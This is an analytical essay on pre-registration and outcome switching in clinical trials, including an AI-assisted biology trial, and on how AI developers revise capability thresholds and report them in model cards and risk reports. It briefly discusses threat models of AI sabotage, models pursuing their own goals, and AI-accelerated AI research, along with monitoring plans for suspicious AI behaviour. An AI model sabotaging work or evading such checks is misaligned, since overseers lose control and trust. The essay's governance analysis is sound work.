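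The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare an article with its registration and protocol, which took COMPare's reviewers between one and seven hours per trial. They also said the journal lacked the space to report every planned outcome, yet it published 63 undeclared new outcomes across its 22 trials. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who run the registers.

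The *Annals* editors argued that researchers sometimes choose a poor outcome at the start and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They are right, but declared changes were allowed by CONSORT and accepted by the COMPare team. The editors' stronger objection was that register entries are often vague or out of date. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from the same period, and authors with three plans on record have a good chance of matching one of them.

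### Registered acupuncture trials

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* describes similar changes to outcomes in acupuncture research. The reviewers found 64 trials that had been registered in advance and named a primary outcome in the published paper. In 25 of them, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one, and in 15 of those 25 the change favoured a significant result. Unlike in the heart trials, registration was not associated with more non-significant results. The primary outcome was significant in 58% of the trials registered in advance and 51% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

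Among trials that missed their primary outcome, 13 of the 27 registered in advance (48%) had spin in their abstracts, compared with 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65%). If registration cut spin by 17 percentage points, it would be well worth having. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 43-point reduction to a 9-point increase. The reviewers would have needed about 130 trials in each group, five times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points.

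The result also depends on a few judgements. If the reviewers had found spin in four more of the 27 registered trials, the two rates would have been 63% and 65%. Khan and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed on about that proportion of verdicts. Registered trials were also larger on average and appeared less often in alternative-medicine journals, so even a clear difference in spin would have been hard to attribute to registration. In any case, registration fixes what researchers measure and leaves them free to describe it as they like.

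### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the registered outcome and a later analysis suggest different conclusions. Language models already outscored experts on written biology tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models could also help beginners do practical work that might be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The staff who assessed the work did not know who was in which group.

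The team registered the trial before participants began. The primary outcome was completing all three "core" tasks, because anyone trying to misuse these skills would need all three.

| Result | With language models | Internet only | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Registered primary outcome |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) | Secondary outcome |
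| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) | Planned supporting analysis |
| Success on a "typical" task, estimated by a model | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Added after the results |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with language models and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

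This is why they built the later model, which pools all five tasks to get more information from the data. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%, but the interval runs from a loss of about a quarter to well over a doubling. Pooling is a reasonable response to a shortage of successes, but researchers have little reason to look for this kind of analysis when the primary outcome succeeds.

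The team departed from its registration in two ways that affected the primary outcome, and disclosed both. It replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It also cut the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original value, explaining that the limited materials it had supplied made the original unrealistic. The team changed the threshold after the laboratory work had finished but before the researchers knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one. Without the original threshold on record, an outsider would have had no reason to ask about the change.

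### How later accounts ranked the findings

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues report the primary outcome first and label the 1.4-fold estimate as post hoc. They conclude the abstract by saying that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with "a modest performance benefit". Both claims are a little stronger than the evidence, because the intervals are compatible with a substantial increase and also with no benefit. A strict reviewer might count the second claim as mild spin, though leaving the post hoc estimate out of the abstract would have hidden useful evidence.

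In their discussion, they go further and say that access to language models "did improve" performance on the cell-culture task. People with language models finished that task about six days sooner, but the difference in how many completed it was significant only among participants who attended most regularly. Readers can see this because the team had decided in advance which group of participants would provide the main result.

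Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also put the primary result first in its public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but called it "our most demanding measure". That is accurate, but it makes a miss sound less important than "primary outcome" would. The summary then reports a "positive trend", with the language-model group ahead at 16 of 17 steps (21 of 22 in the paper). Anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so one early lead can carry through the rest, and the 16 leads are not separate successes.

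After the 5% and 7% completion rates, Active Site also gives a best estimate that the models' effect lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This range matches the one from the later model and is narrower than the range of 0.24 to 2.62 for the registered comparison. Most readers would take the 0.69 to 2.4 range for the margin of error on the two percentages.

In a personal post that METR (2026) published, one of the trial's authors put the lack of a significant overall effect in the main clause and the help at individual steps in a subordinate one. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gave only the primary outcome. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, is at the other extreme. It leads with a secondary outcome and leaves out the 55% who managed the same task without language models.

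Neither result is clearly the favourable one, because an AI developer would prefer to quote the primary outcome and someone campaigning for stronger safeguards would prefer the 1.4. The trial had funders on both sides, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work. Ranking the outcomes by importance in advance is especially useful here, because otherwise each side can lead with the number it likes. Neither number is much evidence about today's models, which are far stronger than those of mid-2025.

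Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the primary outcome. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people in the language-model group did, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, well below the 27% forecast. The trial therefore showed that the models helped novices less than most of the respondents had expected, though it couldn't show whether the models helped at all.

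### Specific plans and outside checks

The best evidence is for making registrations specific. In economics, registration was associated with less p-hacking only when it included a detailed plan. The biology trial shows why detail is useful, because a registration that promised only to measure "success" at each task would have let the team cut its threshold by four-fifths without having to amend the document.

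The case for routine comparison rests mainly on registered reports, where reviewers already have the plan. COMPare supports having outsiders do the checking. *JAMA*'s editors told the COMPare team that they carefully checked manuscripts against protocols, yet 11 of the journal's 13 trials needed a correction letter. Editors also have an interest in finding no problems with a paper they have just accepted.

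None of these studies randomly assigned researchers or journals to different kinds of registration, so the evidence for all three features is suggestive at best. But checking takes little effort compared with the research. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, while COMPare's slowest check took seven hours.

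## How AI developers set and revise capability thresholds

AI developers sometimes revise their thresholds, often while testing new models. Their safety frameworks are public, so outsiders can at least trace how the wording has changed.

### Prose thresholds and test scores

A safety framework sets a danger threshold, which is a prose description of something a model might enable people to do, and uses test scores as indicators of whether the model can do it. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean giving the model to someone who wants a weapon and seeing whether it helps them get one.

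Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

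Neither threshold includes a score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff therefore have to choose the tests, decide which scores would be worrying, and judge how much help is "significant". In McCaslin and colleagues' example, anyone can check whether a model scored below 60% on the troubleshooting test, but experts have to judge how that score relates to real laboratory work. A developer can make a danger threshold harder to reach by changing the tests, without changing the threshold's wording.

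### One threshold, from threat to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest to being numerical. It addresses the threat that AI speeds up AI research so much that every other danger develops very quickly. It is worded as a system that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic counts this threshold as met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the speed Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest speed it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems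 likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Those are informal self-reports, but a threshold based on them would have produced a very different result.

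The main indicator is the slope of a benchmark index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has reached it. The baseline also depends on judgement. Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI, so the faster pace can count as normal. If AI caused some of it, the baseline is too high and the threshold too hard to reach.

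In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, which stated that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, that METR read a private version and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. The published statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

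On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Counting forecasts makes some sense, since benchmark scores rise only after the research that produced them is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not name the future models or give a date in the filing.

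Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and better internal testing of its safeguards. It must have outsiders review any heavily redacted risk report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic's November verdict, however, concerned its pace of research, and the company still judged its newest released model to be below the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the verdict requires outside review.

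### The three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

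| | Anthropic, Version 3.4 | OpenAI, Version 2 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main numbers | Doubled rate of AI progress; replacement of researchers within five times their cost | For Critical self-improvement, a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Alert thresholds may use scores |
| Mainly prose | Both weapons thresholds | Most High and Critical definitions | Critical Capability Levels |
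| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| If a level can't be ruled out | Depends on the threshold | May take precautions before a firm finding | Alert threshold prompts closer assessment |
| Who may change thresholds | Board, on a proposal from the same two officers | Company leadership, after internal review | Google itself |

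Anthropic and OpenAI set very different numerical thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI tripled the speed of progress and further acceleration seemed likely, Anthropic's threshold would be met, but OpenAI's fivefold test would not. OpenAI's Critical level can also be met by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and OpenAI has a lower level called High. Two companies could therefore publish opposite conclusions about similar evidence without either misreporting it.

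None of the three frameworks ties a danger threshold to a fixed score on a named test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework hardly discusses evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the model reports. It also criticizes OpenAI for not yet having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

Developers differ most in how they treat doubt. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counted against the model. Under the current wording, Anthropic has to determine that the doubling has happened or is coming, so doubt about the speed-up leaves the threshold unmet. AI only has to be a plausible cause of the speed-up, however, so doubt about the cause doesn't keep the threshold from being met. For sabotage by AI systems, the danger also only has to be plausible.

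In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary but said that the evidence had made stronger safeguards during training more urgent. Google's alert thresholds reduce the problem of uncertainty about a model's capabilities only if the margin between them and the critical levels is wider than the error in Google's tests.

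### A history of the revisions

The table lists the main revisions. Anthropic's policy was still at version 3.4 in mid-November 2026. OpenAI's latest known framework is version 2, though Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

| Date | Framework | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI Beta | First version, with four risk levels |
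| May 2024 | Google | First version |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Drops tests named in advance; adds a threshold for AI research |
| February 2025 | Google | Second version |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds a weapons threshold for state programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Reduces the levels to High and Critical; removes persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrows the list of attackers its security must stop |
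| September 2025 | Google | Third version; adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | Clarifies the doubling; gives its trust powers over outside review |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Redefines CB-2 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrows the AI research threshold |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, and decided to handle it through other policies. Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing and quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief.

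Fortune (2025) instead emphasised that, under its revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical capabilities if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. This contrast somewhat overstates the change, because the limit in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied to risk after safeguards, while the newer levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. The clause about rivals still loosens OpenAI's policy, because another company's decision can now change what OpenAI requires of itself.

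Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. Under the earlier wording, a model reached the threshold by significantly helping a team, for example a moderately resourced one with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model has to replace a rare specialist, which makes it harder. Anthropic's stated reason, "to better track the threat model of concern", would fit a change that made the threshold either easier or harder to reach.

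### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Before Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under Version 2.2 of the policy, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds or had stronger safeguards in place.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its promise to delay development now applies in two situations:

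- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

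Both situations are likely to be hard to establish, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. It added in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

The rewrite also removed an earlier warning level, a threshold in place since March 2025 for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later with only the higher threshold for AI research. A separate threshold for sabotage kept part of the old requirement, an argument that the model would not cause serious harm by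 pursuing goals of its own.

Anthropic made the rewrite mainly because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It had also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

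In exchange, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. Transformer's headline was *The end of voluntary pauses*. Both descriptions have some basis, since Anthropic now publishes more about its risks but promises less about how it will respond if those risks are high.

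Requiring a developer to argue that risk is low is a safeguard only if someone can reject the argument when it is weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the first report under the new policy, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The policy lets outside reviewers publish such findings, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is good enough.

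### Correcting a threshold or escaping it

Developers have good reasons to revise some thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, partly to have a threshold in place while it learned more. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't warrant those safeguards, and decided that it should trigger further testing instead.

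Tests also become less useful once models score near the maximum, because they can't distinguish a model that has just reached a dangerous level from one far beyond it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached that point. A developer that kept such a test because it was chosen in advance would be putting procedure ahead of safety.

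Critics can answer that a threshold doesn't bind a company that can move it after seeing the results. The timing of several revisions supports this objection. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. OpenAI replaced its framework the day before it released its o3 model in April 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, eight days before first applying the standard. It also dropped its entry-level research threshold just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that level.

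Each change had a stated reason, and some of the reasons are convincing. Anthropic argued, for example, that rushing tests made them worse, which is probably true. But a company can always find a good reason to relax a rule that has become hard to follow, much as researchers look for flaws in a trial's design after the trial fails.

The November verdict supports the developers' side. Anthropic declared its own threshold met based on a forecast, in the month it planned to sell shares to the public, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that revised thresholds only to avoid reaching them would hardly have done this. However, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that the threshold looked crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so denying it would have been awkward.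 Meeting the threshold also restricts Anthropic less than it would have in 2025, because the promise to hold back now depends on competitors.

### Checks on a revision

Three checks can help outsiders tell a correction from an escape.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, when the measured acceleration was close to 2. The company specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The new wording probably didn't decide the August verdict, because progress was speeding up. Timing alone can't show whether a result prompted a revision, since companies test their models almost continuously and nearly every revision will follow some result.

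The biology researchers changed their threshold without knowing who was in which group. At Anthropic, the two officers who propose changes to the policy also give final approval to the risk reports, so they almost certainly know the results. The company attributes the July revision to issues that had "come up in discussion", but its changelog does not record which results the people in that discussion had seen. Anthropic could easily record this. It could also ask its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any change to a threshold that a current model is close to reaching. At present, it only has to consult the Trust on policy changes.

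**Is the result against the old threshold still public?** Anthropic partly passes this check for the entry-level research threshold it dropped in February 2026, because it had already published its latest model's result against that threshold. To pass fully, it would also have to report how later models compare with the threshold. Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which preserves the original wording and target dates of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed.

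Secrecy can prevent this check even when the old wording is available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

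That may justify hiding what is driving the acceleration, but saying whether the threshold was met would reveal much less. In August, Anthropic could have added one sentence stating whether it would have met the threshold as worded before the July revision.

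## What model reports conclude when a score passes a threshold

A developer applies its thresholds to a particular model in the model report. If the model's score passes one, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, test the model further, or argue that the score overstates the model's danger. This argument is sometimes correct, because some tests are poor indicators of danger and nearly all become less informative as models improve. It is also the response that takes the least effort, so readers need a way to check it.

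### Claude Opus 4.5 and the staff survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its entry-level research threshold still applied, so the company had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model scored below the cutoffs Anthropic had chosen for benchmark tasks, the company could rule out that ability without much further argument.

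Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 that the model had "roughly reached" the rule-out scores (p. 12) and had "just barely reached" them (p. 13). The results for individual tasks start on page 134. Many scores came from whichever training snapshot of the model did best. This raises the scores a little, but it is the cautious choice for a danger threshold.

Reaching a rule-out score doesn't put a model over the danger threshold, but Anthropic now needed other evidence. It surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, its programming tool. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic also judged that the model would be unable to collaborate as a junior researcher does or stay on course for several weeks.

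The difference between short tasks and a whole job is a good reason not to panic about the scores, and it was just as good a reason before the results came in. The survey is weaker evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Anthropic's criterion for it was lenient. It required only that a majority think the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and that a majority put its boost to productivity below threefold. If a quarter of heavy users thought the model could do the job, that should worry anyone, but a survey of 18 would still produce a majority of noes about 98% of the time.

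The result was much better than the criterion required. If a quarter of heavy users held that view, and users answered independently, the chance of finding none among 18 would be about 0.6%. The bigger problem is that all 18 worked for Anthropic and could have made the same mistake, for example about how well the model would do with better supporting software. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with very good supporting software were not far from the threshold.

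Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the model report. He relied partly on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that the model was not a huge leap from earlier ones. Few readers could fill the gaps in the published evidence this way.

The verdict had fewer consequences than one might expect. If Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply a security standard that it already applied to the model, and to argue that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic promised to publish such an argument for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it could avoid "difficult calls about edge cases". This is better than relying on a survey when a test is no longer informative, because the safeguard no longer depends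 on the test. Opus 4.5 itself received only a preliminary audit, though Anthropic strongly believed that it could have made the full argument.

Its verdict on biological weapons was harder to reach. The threshold at the time was the ability to raise a second-tier state's weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. In a trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but their plans still contained enough errors to be unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the evidence was "less clear" than it would like and that its understanding of the states concerned was limited.

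The report first mentions this doubt on page 12. The abstract, on page 3, describes a "broadly well-aligned model" and states the safety standard Anthropic chose, but doesn't mention that ruling out the next level had become difficult. Someone who read only the abstract would probably be surprised by page 14. This is a mild case of selective emphasis in an otherwise unusually frank report.

### From test scores to the pace of research

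Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, went well past at least one rule-out score. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with experimental supporting software. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The critique objects that the conclusion now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the more sympathetic commentator thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down".

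METR (2026) examined a survey of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before models could fully automate it. By the autumn, METR's measurements suggested that such a speedup was happening.

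The evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions changed over the following year:

| Model | Date | Main finding on AI research | What carried the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Rule-out scores "roughly reached" | Survey of 18 staff and general impressions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 427-fold speed-up against a threshold of 100 | Survey of 16 staff and general impressions |
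| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model | Comparison with that model |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | About as capable as Claude Mythos 5 | Comparison with Mythos 5 and with human researchers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Level with Claude Mythos 5.1 or slightly above | Measured pace of development, outside testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Pace estimated at 1.88 times the earlier rate | Judgement that using the model doesn't double the pace |

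The comparisons in the middle of the table make sense for a model that is no better than one already in use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic could argue, without repeating every test, that the model added no new risk. But such a comparison relies entirely on the earlier verdict, so if Anthropic had been wrong about the stronger model, it would be wrong about this one too. Small increases also add up. Ten successive gains of 7% almost double a score, though each could look too small to matter.

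By the time of Opus 5, the task-based tests were of little further use. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi judged them "fully saturated" and saw no sign that Anthropic was fixing this. Anthropic argued in the model report that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. That may well be true, but readers outside the company have no obvious way to check it.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic again based its conclusion on measurements. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development, and that outside testing was consistent with this. The executive summary gives the conclusion and both reasons, which is an improvement on the abstract for Opus 4.5.

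Taken literally, though, the phrase "AI-attributable 2×" is stricter than Anthropic's policy. The policy requires the overall pace to double and automation to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. If progress ran at 2.2 times the normal pace and AI accounted for two-thirds of the increase, the overall pace would have more than doubled, but AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times normal. The phrase may be shorthand and probably made no difference in September, but it could matter if a later report used it when the pace was slightly above twice the normal rate.

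The estimates rose quickly. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 report gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, the report for a model called Haiku gave about 1.7, and the figure reached about 1.9 once the calculation included Anthropic's newest internal models. The threshold concerns the company's pace of research, which depends on models the public hasn't seen, but a model report describes only the model the company is releasing. So a trend fitted only to released models will tend to show an acceleration late.

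### One report in two versions

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the clearest case of a public conclusion that sounded firmer than its evidence. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

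That sentence would have changed how most readers understood the public version. Leaving it out is selective reporting, which is worse than selective emphasis. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The omission did not necessarily hide a serious danger. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A threshold that gives early warning should sometimes be crossed while the risk is still low. This makes Anthropic's wording harder to understand, because Anthropic could have admitted the doubt and still defended its conclusion about risk.

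METR's own assessment of research at Anthropic has a similar limitation. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

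Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he did not dispute METR's findings, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and an estimate of 1.88

Four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it.

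The model report put the pace of progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the result was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 times that Anthropic refitted the trend. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it did not believe its internal use of the model doubled its progress, and pointed to the model's remaining limitations. The commentary calls this "motivated grasping at straws" and argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met.

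The figures make it more likely than not that the pace was still below 2, but a one-in-three chance of a doubling is far too high to rule one out. Under Anthropic's policy, that doubt alone leaves the threshold unmet, though the company declared it met in its stock-market filing the next day. The two documents are compatible, because the model report covered one model's effect and the filing covered the company's future progress, but someone who had read only the model report would have been badly misinformed about where Anthropic stood.

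METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. The same commentary speculates that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to keep it under the threshold, but its only direct evidence is the difference between the versions. Weakening the public model would not have helped much, because the threshold concerns Anthropic's own rate of progress, and a stronger version would still count if staff kept using it.

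The report also gave results for the higher weapons threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace a rare specialist. Teams of experts used the model on difficult research exercises, and graders scored their reports. None of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. thezvi agreed, but asked what number would have led to a different conclusion. The estimate rose by almost 80%, but without such a number readers can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

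### Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google sets alert thresholds that a model is supposed to cross before it reaches a danger threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared the safety reporting of eight AI companies, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against two danger thresholds for cybersecurity, one for attacks the model carries out alone and one for "uplift", or help to a human attacker. Google judged that the model had reached neither, but that it had crossed the alert threshold for uplift.

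This is consistent, and Google disclosed the alert. It tested the two kinds of danger separately, using hacking puzzles at three levels of difficulty for independent attacks and eight challenges covering four general skills for uplift. The alert therefore showed which kind of danger needed a closer look.

Readers could not judge the margin. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, thought Google's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, but he complained that Google did not give its thresholds or explain what would change its mind. With only eight challenges, each additional success raises the score by 12.5 percentage points. If the test score alone determined the danger level, a threshold "slightly below" that level might be a single challenge below it.

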